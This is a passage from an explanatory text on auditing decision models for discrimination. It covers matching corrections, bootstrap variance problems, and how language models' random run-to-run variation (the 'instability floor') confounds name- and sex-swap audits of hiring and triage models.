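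The correction works better with more data. Abadie and Imbens point out that its error is small if the matches are close or the estimate of μ is accurate. Economists often test it on data from a randomised job-training experiment, which found that training raised earnings by about $1,790. They replace the control group with people from outside the experiment and check whether matching gives the same answer. The table shows results from *Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Hui and Chan, 2026).

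| People compared with each trainee | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,140 | $1,820 |
| 64 | −$320 | $2,320 |
| The whole comparison group | −$3,650 | $1,830 |

The corrected estimates have standard errors of $770 to $1,260, so two of them are so close to $1,790 partly by luck. But as the number of neighbours grows, the corrected estimates stay in a similar range, while the uncorrected ones change sign.

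### When the auditor can query the model

With query access, the auditor doesn't need to estimate μ, because the model will return its decision on any application marked "male". Replacing μ̂(x) with f(x, a) gives

[f(x′, a) − f(x, d)] − [f(x′, a) − f(x, a)] = f(x, a) − f(x, d)

The man's application cancels out, leaving only the swap test, so the result would be the same with any other man, no matter how much he differed from the woman.

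Matching is still necessary when the auditor has only a log, or wants to include the effect of proxies. To include that effect, the auditor has to leave the suspected proxy out of both the matching and the estimate of μ. Suppose a lender penalises gaps in employment, and the auditor matches women to men on income alone. A woman with a gap may then flip when matched to a man with the same income and no gap, which is the effect the auditor wants to detect. If μ̂ also takes the gap into account, it will predict this difference and the correction will remove it. μ̂ should estimate how often the model accepts men with a given income, whatever their employment history. The auditor can't get this rate from the model alone, because the model needs a value for the gap as input, and only data on real men show how common gaps are at each income.

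### What a sharp threshold changes

Abadie and Imbens' proof that the correction works requires the average outcome to change smoothly with the features. Earnings may roughly meet this condition, but a deterministic model's decisions jump at the cut-off if the log contains every feature the model uses. A smooth estimate then corrects too little for pairs that straddle the cut-off and creates differences within pairs on the same side of it. For example, the woman earning 72 and the man earning 80 both succeed, but the fitted line predicts a gap of 0.17 between them, so their corrected difference is −0.17.

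The other main assumptions (random sampling, overlap, and comparability between men and women with the same recorded features) don't depend on the type of outcome.

Smoothness is more plausible if the log omits a feature or loan officers overrule some of the model's decisions, because the acceptance rate may then rise gradually. But these conditions also put comparability at risk. If the omitted feature differs between men and women who look alike in the log, the correction can't remove the resulting error.

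A corrected difference of 0.89 is also neither a flip nor the absence of one. The auditor gets a corrected net rate, but no corrected F+, F− or gross rate, and can't use McNemar's test. If the log contains scores, it is usually better to correct those, because scores tend to change more gradually than decisions. (The scores of a decision tree still jump.)

### Excluding distant matches

Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest a simpler remedy, a limit on distance. The income example shows how unpredictable the limit's effect can be with few people.

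| Maximum distance (thousands) | Women kept | Flips | Net flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Tightening the limit makes the result worse at first, because it drops women whose pairs had led to the right answer. An auditor who chose the limit after seeing the results could report anything from 0 to 25 percent.

The zero in the last row also means little, because the model accepted both of the remaining women and F+ could only have been zero. The limit excluded four women, three of whom the model had refused. An auditor who sets a limit should report how the model treated the people it excludes, and can also calculate the most they could have changed the result. Here, the net rate for all six women would have been 50 percent if only the three refused women had flipped, and −17 percent if only the accepted one had.

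If people are matched on income alone, a limit of $1,000 ensures that only women within $1,000 of the cut-off can flip falsely. A limit on an average distance such as Gower's gives much weaker protection. With ten features, a limit of 0.02 allows two people who agree on the other nine to differ in income by a fifth of its range, or $20,000 if incomes span $100,000. The auditor can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each feature that is likely to matter.

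### More neighbours, and rematching

Comparing each woman with several men averages out some of the noise in the men's decisions, but most of the benefit comes from the first few men. Abadie and Imbens show that, for a single continuous feature and a test that matches in both directions, using one neighbour gives at most 50 percent more variance than the most precise estimator possible, and using five gives at most 10 percent more. Further neighbours add little precision but are less similar, as the uncorrected job-training results show. If the model is deterministic and the log is complete, men with the same features always get the same decision, so there is no such noise to average out and little reason to accept worse matches.

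Hui and Chan propose a different way to use more of the men:

1. Match each woman to her nearest man.
2. Find the men who are not yet anyone's counterpart.
3. Assign each of these men to the woman nearest to him.
4. Compare the decision on each woman with the average decision on all the men she now has.

In the income example, the man earning 60 is unused, and the woman nearest to him earns 55. Matching him to her gives her two counterparts, both accepted. The net flip rate remains 17 percent because the false flip comes from the woman earning 48, whose only counterpart is still the man earning 53.

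Hui and Chan simulated groups of 100 people in which 5 percent belonged to the smaller group, with one feature distributed identically in both. Rematching cut the variance by about half. It could not have cut it much further, because with one counterpart per person, half the noise comes from the smaller group's own outcomes, which rematching doesn't change. The benefit shrank as the groups became closer in size. In further simulations with one feature, rematching was more accurate than ordinary matching for every number of initial neighbours. With six features, both methods needed the bias correction to do well.

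These simulations used continuous outcomes with random noise, not yes-or-no decisions. The theory behind rematching also assumes that outcomes vary among people with identical features, and that the average outcome changes continuously with those features. A deterministic model with a cut-off violates both assumptions.

When women are scarce, rematching also loses much of the advantage of having many men to choose from. With 40 women and 4,000 men, the last step matches each woman to about 100 men on average. With five features, these men are typically about 2.5 times as far from her as her nearest man, because the search starts from the men.

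Hui and Chan also apply the method to the job-training data, where it lowers the one-sided p-value from 7.4 to 4.9 percent. They attribute this to greater precision, but most of the drop comes from a higher estimate, $2,020 instead of $1,820, which is further from the experimental result. The standard error falls only from $1,260 to $1,220, which alone would lower the p-value to 6.8 percent.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

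An auditor who reports a matched flip rate also needs to know how much it would vary from sample to sample. The ordinary bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling people and matching them again. Abadie and Imbens (2008), in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*, prove that this method is not generally valid with a fixed number of neighbours, even with a single feature and no bias that persists in large samples.

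When there are many men, about 37 percent of them are missing from any one bootstrap resample. If a woman's counterpart is missing, she is matched with another man, and the estimate changes by the difference between the two men's outcomes. That difference has twice the variance of one man's outcome, so the bootstrap exaggerates the uncertainty.

An earlier version of the paper, Abadie and Imbens (2006), calculates the bootstrap's error for a simple case in which men's outcomes are pure noise and women's are constant. In large samples with α women per man, the true variance multiplied by the number of women is 1 + 1.5α, while the bootstrap gives about 1.74 + 1.24α on average.

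| Women per man | True variance | Bootstrap variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.98 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

The bootstrap interval is about 27 percent too wide when there are few women, which may hide a real difference, and about 6 percent too narrow when there are few men, which may suggest one that doesn't exist. In simulations with 100 people in each group, the 95 percent interval contained the true value about 97 percent of the time. These errors are modest, but they don't disappear with more data and could be larger in other cases.

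Lin and Han (2024), in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, show that the ordinary bootstrap becomes valid if the number of neighbours, k, grows with the sample size, n. When each woman has many counterparts, losing some of them barely changes their average. With one feature, both k²/n and log(n/k)/k must approach zero. In a log of 300 people with k = 10, both quantities are about a third, so the theorem gives the auditor little reason to trust the bootstrap. With more features, the auditor also needs the bias correction, which again requires a smooth outcome.

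*Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation for Matching-Based Average Treatment Effect Estimators* (Shi, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) uses a "multiplier" bootstrap, which reweights observations at random, and gives explicit limits on the error. For one feature and balanced groups, the error of the normal approximation is at most of order k⁵/√n + 1/√k. Ignoring constants, this is about 157 for 400 people and k = 5. The limit is uninformative for small audits because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

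Several alternatives work with a fixed number of neighbours. *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects* (Otsu and Rai, 2015) uses a "wild" bootstrap, which resamples residuals instead of people. After bias correction, it remains valid with several features. Subsampling recalculates the estimate on smaller samples. Lin and Han also list methods that resample whole matched sets, draw fewer people than the original sample contains, or combine many small bootstraps.

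The simplest choice for an auditor is probably Abadie and Imbens' variance formula, which needs no resampling. With one counterpart per woman, it is

variance = [Σ(D − D̄)² + ΣK(K − 1)σ̂²] / n_d²

The first sum runs over the women, where D is a pair's difference and D̄ the average difference. The second runs over the men, where K is the number of women matched to a man. σ̂² is an estimate of the noise in his decision, equal to half the squared difference between his decision and that of the man most similar to him. In the income example the sums are 0.83 and 1, which gives a standard error of 23 percentage points. If the auditor ignored the reuse of men and left out the second sum, it would be 15 points. (Six women are too few for a normal approximation, so this only illustrates the calculation.)

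None of these methods measures match error.

### A field experiment as a reference

Experiments that randomise a protected attribute can be used to check such corrections against a known average effect. *The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, uses an experiment on age discrimination in hiring. Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were aged about 30, 50 or 65 and had comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19 percent of the youngest group and 14 percent of the two older groups combined.

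Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks and selected the 16 percent of applicants with the highest predictions. They measured the gap between young and older applicants' false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of people without a callback whom the model selected. They then used a common fairness method that equalises callback rates in the training data, in this case by deleting some older applicants whom employers didn't call. This seemed to remove the bias against older applicants, and even to reverse it.

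But the test data still contained the employers' discriminatory decisions. Sariola and colleagues therefore estimated how age had affected each applicant's chances by fitting a random forest and comparing its predictions with the age set to "young" and to "older". This amounts to a swap test on a model of the employers. They then moved callbacks from some young applicants to an equal number of older ones, until both groups had the same callback rate. The table shows the gap for a random forest. A positive number means the forest favoured young applicants.

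| Training data | Test data | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 |
| Equalised callback rates | Original | −3.1 |
| Equalised callback rates | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 |

With a neural network, the gap in the third row was 9.5 points, the hidden disparity of about 10 percent that the paper highlights. Also repairing the training data cut the random forest's gap by 60 percent and lowered its AUC by about one percentage point.

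The experiment shows convincingly that biased labels can make a biased model look fair. The evidence that the repair works is weaker. Because of the randomisation, the researchers know that the callback rates should be equal, but not which applicants suffered discrimination. In the final row, a model trained on repaired data is also tested against labels repaired by the same method, which favours the repair. The published algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated advantage from being young. These should be the people whom age harmed least, so this may be a misprint. The models were also poor predictors, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.59.

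Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the applicants' true quality, that the repair may introduce new biases, and that they studied only one dataset and a few fairness methods. Their models took age as an input, so they could also have run a swap test, which needs no labels.

The same data could provide a direct test of matching on small samples. Sariola and colleagues resampled the résumés so that 90 percent of young applicants and 10 percent of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers favoured. Researchers could draw a few hundred résumés from such a sample, match young and older applicants, and see which corrections recover the gap of just under 5 points measured in the randomised experiment.

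## Separating a language model's random variation from a real effect

A language model's input is text and may have no separate field for sex, so the auditor edits only the words that reveal a person's group. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" and kept the symptoms, pulse and blood pressure the same. Other audits change only a name or a short description of the person.

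The two texts in a flip test should differ only in the attribute being tested. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a medical agent, a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient. An earlier version of their test added "with limited English proficiency" to some patients' descriptions and nothing to the others', so the presence of extra words, rather than the patient's English, could have caused a flip. They then gave every description a language entry, either "full English" or "limited English".

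A language model can give different answers to the same text because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. Even with a perfect edit, an auditor can therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the edit, a problem that doesn't arise with a deterministic model. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a patient with signs of a heart attack, for whom the agent recommended intensive care on one run but not on the next. If an auditor had changed the patient's sex between those runs, sex would have seemed to cause the difference. The instability floor is the rate at which two runs on identical text produce different decisions.

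### How the floor and the effect combine

Suppose a model accepts a woman's application with probability p_d, and the same application under a man's name with probability p_a. Two runs on the woman's version disagree if one accepts and the other refuses, which can happen in either order, so the floor for her version is

2p_d(1 − p_d)

and the floor for the man's version is 2p_a(1 − p_a). If the auditor runs each version once, the chance of a flip is

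p_d(1 − p_a) + p_a(1 − p_d) = p_d + p_a − 2p_d p_a

The average of the two floors is p_d + p_a − p_d² − p_a². Subtracting this from the chance of a flip leaves p_d² + p_a² − 2p_d p_a, which is (p_a − p_d)². This gives the result that Bellibatlu and colleagues derive for yes-or-no decisions and independent runs:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p_a − p_d)²

The difference p_a − p_d is the effect of the swap. For a deterministic model, both floors are zero, so the swap caused every flip. The table shows what happens when the model is not deterministic.

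| Woman's version accepted | Man's version accepted | Her floor | His floor | Expected flip rate | Expected net flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the man's name raises the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, but this puts the flip rate only 0.01 above the average floor of 0.45. In the third row, the effect is just as large, but the flip rate is below the floor for the woman's version. A flip rate at or below the floor therefore doesn't show that a model is fair, though an auditor who measured only the woman's floor might declare it fair.

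The net rate is much more sensitive than the flip rate because it equals the effect, while the flip rate exceeds the floor by only the square of the effect. If every case had the probabilities in the second row, an auditor would need about 360 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the net rate. Telling a flip rate of 46 percent from one of 45 percent would take more than 19,000 cases, even if the auditor knew the floor exactly.

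The auditor can also test whether flips favor one direction, without measuring the noise floor. If the swap has no effect, random flips are equally likely to go either way, so McNemar's test remains valid with one run of each version. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this test using acceptance probabilities like those of their main model. When the swap raised the probability by 10 points in every case, the test detected the effect 44 percent of the time with 100 cases and 94 percent of the time with 300. When the swap raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the rest, the test found a difference only 5 percent of the time with 300 cases, no more often than it would if the swap had no effect.

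To find effects that cancel in this way, the auditor has to run both versions of each case repeatedly. The disagreement rate between versions, minus the average disagreement rate within each version, estimates the squared effect for that case. This takes many runs. For a single application whose two versions have acceptance probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the auditor would need about 350 runs of each version to detect the difference with 80 percent power.

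### How large the floor is

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor on 16 invented patient cases, or vignettes. In each one, the agent judged the urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided whether to admit the patient, prescribed treatment and wrote up the case. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. They ran each vignette ten times without changing anything, which gives 45 pairs of runs per vignette and 4,320 comparisons across all vignettes and decisions.

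The main model was a hosted model that the researchers' software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. Its answers to the same prompt differed in 374 comparisons, a floor of 8.7 percent (95 percent interval 5.6 to 11.7). The rate ranged from 2.2 percent for intensive care to 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so the high floor for that decision may partly reflect a vague question. Excluding that decision lowers the overall floor to 6.8 percent.

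An average floor also hides large differences between cases. In 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, all ten runs agreed. In the other 21, which account for the whole floor, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. The floor will therefore be higher when an auditor picks more borderline cases.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The two smallest models of known size, with about 4 billion parameters each, were at opposite ends of this range. Among these six, model size was therefore not a useful guide to stability, so an auditor has to measure the floor on the model under audit.

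Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the model's random variation on both versions of the text, separately for each decision, with the runs in random order. Random order matters because a hosted model can change without notice. If the auditor ran all the women's versions on Monday and all the men's on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like discrimination.

### Temperature zero and voting

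The simplest way to reduce random variation is to set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Another option is to run each text five times and take the majority decision. The table shows how both affected the floor.

| Model | Default settings | Majority of five runs | Temperature zero |
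|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.3% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 15.2% | 2.7% |

The researchers ran the four models with temperature-zero results on their own computer. They also tested a hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, whose floor fell from 10.0 percent at temperature one to 2.4 percent at zero. Some disagreement can remain at temperature zero because a server processes several users' requests together, and the mix of requests changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Engineers have demonstrated software that avoids this, but it runs more slowly.

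Voting cut the main model's floor by 39 percent, with a wide interval of 18 to 64 percent. It helps most when the model makes the same decision in a clear majority of runs. If the model accepts an application half the time, the majority of five runs is also "accept" half the time, so voting doesn't reduce the variation.

Both methods also change what the auditor is testing. Suppose a bank's model accepts the woman's version of an application 30 percent of the time and the man's 40 percent. If temperature zero makes the more likely decision certain, the model rejects both versions and the audit shows no effect. With probabilities of 49 and 51 percent, a tiny effect instead becomes a certain flip. Voting distorts effects less. It widens the gap between 30 and 40 percent to about 15 points but shrinks a gap between 5 and 10 percent to less than one point. An auditor should therefore test the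 model at the settings the bank uses and treat results at other settings as extra information.

### How four cases misled the researchers

Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated the floor from four vignettes and got 13.6 percent, compared with 8.7 percent in their later study of 16. With four vignettes, two of the six decisions seemed never to vary, and the ranking of the others was different. The agent's urgency rating also flipped in exactly the vignettes where its numerical urgency score varied most, which seemed to explain the instability. With 16 vignettes, this pattern reversed, and all 55 disagreements about urgency came from the half with the least variable scores.

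The researchers' first trial of demographic swaps, which used the same small number of vignettes and one run each, could have produced a false finding. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed six of 24 decisions, and repeating the original description changed five. Without that repeat, the six changes would have looked like a strong effect. The comparison was also flawed. After the model declined one request about prescribing, the researchers reworded it for the original description only, so the new wording may have caused some of the flips.

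The floor also affects how many cases an audit needs. Bellibatlu and colleagues aim for 25 expected flips under no effect, which gives

number of cases = 25 / floor

The four-vignette estimate gives 25/0.136, or 184 cases, and the 16-vignette estimate gives 289. For individual decisions, the number ranges from 140 cases for caution with controlled drugs to 1,125 for intensive care. Even 16 vignettes may be too few to settle the figure. When the researchers added the 16 vignettes in a random order, the estimated floor was 3.9 percent after four, 6.2 after eight, 9.4 after twelve and 8.7 after all sixteen. An auditor who stopped after the first four would have planned for 641 cases.

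The target of 25 flips is a planning convention and doesn't guarantee adequate power, as the researchers acknowledge. With 25 flips, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if they split at least 18 to 7. In an audit of 289 cases, that split is a net difference of 11 flips, or 3.8 percent of cases. To detect a smaller effect, an auditor needs more cases, no matter how many times the model runs on each.

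### Names and templates as samples

Running a model again is easy, so an audit with few cases can still produce many responses. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese language models, collected 45,600 responses about diagnosis and treatment using 19 clinical cases, each with 32 descriptions of the patient and 25 runs per description. The repeated runs measure the models' behaviour on those 19 cases precisely, but they give little evidence of how much the results would differ with another 19.

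The same is true of names. Suppose an auditor uses K names for each group and runs the model R times on each. If τ² is the variance between names within a group and σ² the variance between runs on the same name, the variance of the group's average score is

τ²/K + σ²/(KR)

More runs per name reduce only the variance that comes from differences between runs. Suppose a score out of 100 has a standard deviation of 2 points between names and 6 points between runs. With fifty names and one run each, the average score has a variance of 4/50 + 36/50, or 0.8. With five names, the variance is at least 4/5, also 0.8, however many times the auditor runs the model on each name.

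*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate, found differences of 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 between group averages in the four comparisons that survived its checks. But it used only five names per group, so it couldn't separate the effect of the group from that of the particular names. The best remedy is to use many names and treat each name as one observation. If there are several runs per name, the auditor should average each name's runs before calculating a confidence interval.

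The choice of names doesn't always affect results much. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40 names and found almost no variation between names within a group. Leaving out any one name changed their main results by at most 0.02 standard deviations. They could establish this only because they used many names. They had fewer application templates, with 12 each for hiring, lending and triage.

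When there are few templates, each name should appear on every template. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their main audit but not in a smaller test of whether the instructions' wording mattered. In that test, Black names happened to be on weaker job applications, which scored 2.96 out of 5 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. One new wording then seemed to penalise Black applicants by 0.32 points. When they compared the same applications, the apparent penalty shrank to 0.01.

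How the text signals a group can also affect the result. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared different cues for the same groups across 14.8 million prompts. The cues' effects on the models' responses only partly overlapped, and the apparent bias could differ in both size and direction. An audit that uses only names therefore can't rule out discrimination based on dialect or an explicit mention of race.

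### Two audits of hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger name-swap audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* For each of 6,006 real job postings, they created four pairs of fictitious candidates. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They then asked 14 models whether to call each candidate. The table shows four of the models, each tested on 24,024 pairs.

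| Model | Only white name called | Only Black name called | Gross flip rate | Net rate in favour of white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two weakly favoured them, and four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, although the older generation is a single model.

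The researchers set the temperature to zero, assumed that this made the decisions deterministic, and reported no repeat runs. Random flips should go equally in both directions, so they should have little effect on the net rates. But they could explain the result for GPT-oss-120b, whose decisions flipped twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo's and almost equally in both directions. The names could also have had real effects that cancelled out. Running the same applications again would have helped to separate these two explanations. The confidence intervals account for similarities between pairs from the same posting but not for the reuse of names, so they may be too narrow.

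Vohra and Ravikiran's audit was smaller but tested more response formats. Five models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.092. The difference in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an estimated 0.11 places. This was at least as large as any estimated demographic effect on rank, but the difference between them was too uncertain to tell which was larger.

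Vohra and Ravikiran also checked that their method could detect discrimination by adding known disparities to the triage rankings. It measured an added disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. A null result on these rankings is therefore stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. They acknowledge that temperature zero doesn't make a model deterministic, and that their intervals don't separately account for variation between runs.

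### Audits of medical decisions

Young and Matthews measured the variation between repeat runs for only one model. They used real emergency records to build 9,346 pairs of patients differing in sex and first name, then asked five models to rate each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. They had decided in advance to treat a flip rate below 5 percent as random variation. When they ran 499 patients through Gemini 3 Flash twice, only two ratings changed, a random flip rate of 0.4 percent. All five models had flip rates above 5 percent in the main test, and Young and Matthews concluded that all five were sensitive to gender.

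Another part of Young and Matthews's experiment suggests that the threshold was far too low for some of the models. In a "blind" version, they removed the name, sex and age from both texts in each pair. This should make the texts identical, so any difference between their ratings should be random. They present this version as a test of whether hiding the information reduces bias, but the results can also serve as a rough instability floor.

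| Model | Flip rate after swap | Flip rate between blind texts | Flips against women per flip against men, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

A flip against women means that the model rated the female version as less urgent. DeepSeek flipped almost exactly as often on blind texts as after the swap, so its flip rate alone gives no sign of bias. But after the swap, about 770 flips went against women and 360 against men, whereas the blind flips split evenly. This is strong evidence of a real effect, and it fits the formula. The net rate is about 4.4 percent, and a uniform effect of that size would add only 0.2 percentage points to the flip rate. (The comparison is approximate, because the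 formula is for yes-or-no decisions and removing a patient's age may itself make the ratings less stable.)

Nemotron's high flip rate, by contrast, is probably mostly random variation, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero for every model. Nemotron's outputs still lean slightly against men, which the flip rate alone wouldn't show.

A change of hosting service may explain another of Young and Matthews's results. For Gemini, changing only the patient's sex flipped 19.2 percent of ratings and changing only the name flipped 18.5 percent, but changing both flipped 11.7 percent. They suggest that a name matching the patient's sex makes the ratings more stable. However, they ran the single changes on a different service from the original texts. Removing both name and sex on that second service also flipped 18.0 percent of ratings, so much of the difference may come from Gemini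 rating the same text differently on the two services. The repeat-run test doesn't test for this, because both runs used the same service.

The largest of these medical audits, by Omar and colleagues (2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. Omar and colleagues also ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this checks the overall distribution of answers, not whether individual decisions stay the same. For example, a model that admitted a random half of its patients on each run would always have an admission rate of 50 percent, but its decisions would differ between two runs for about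 half the patients.
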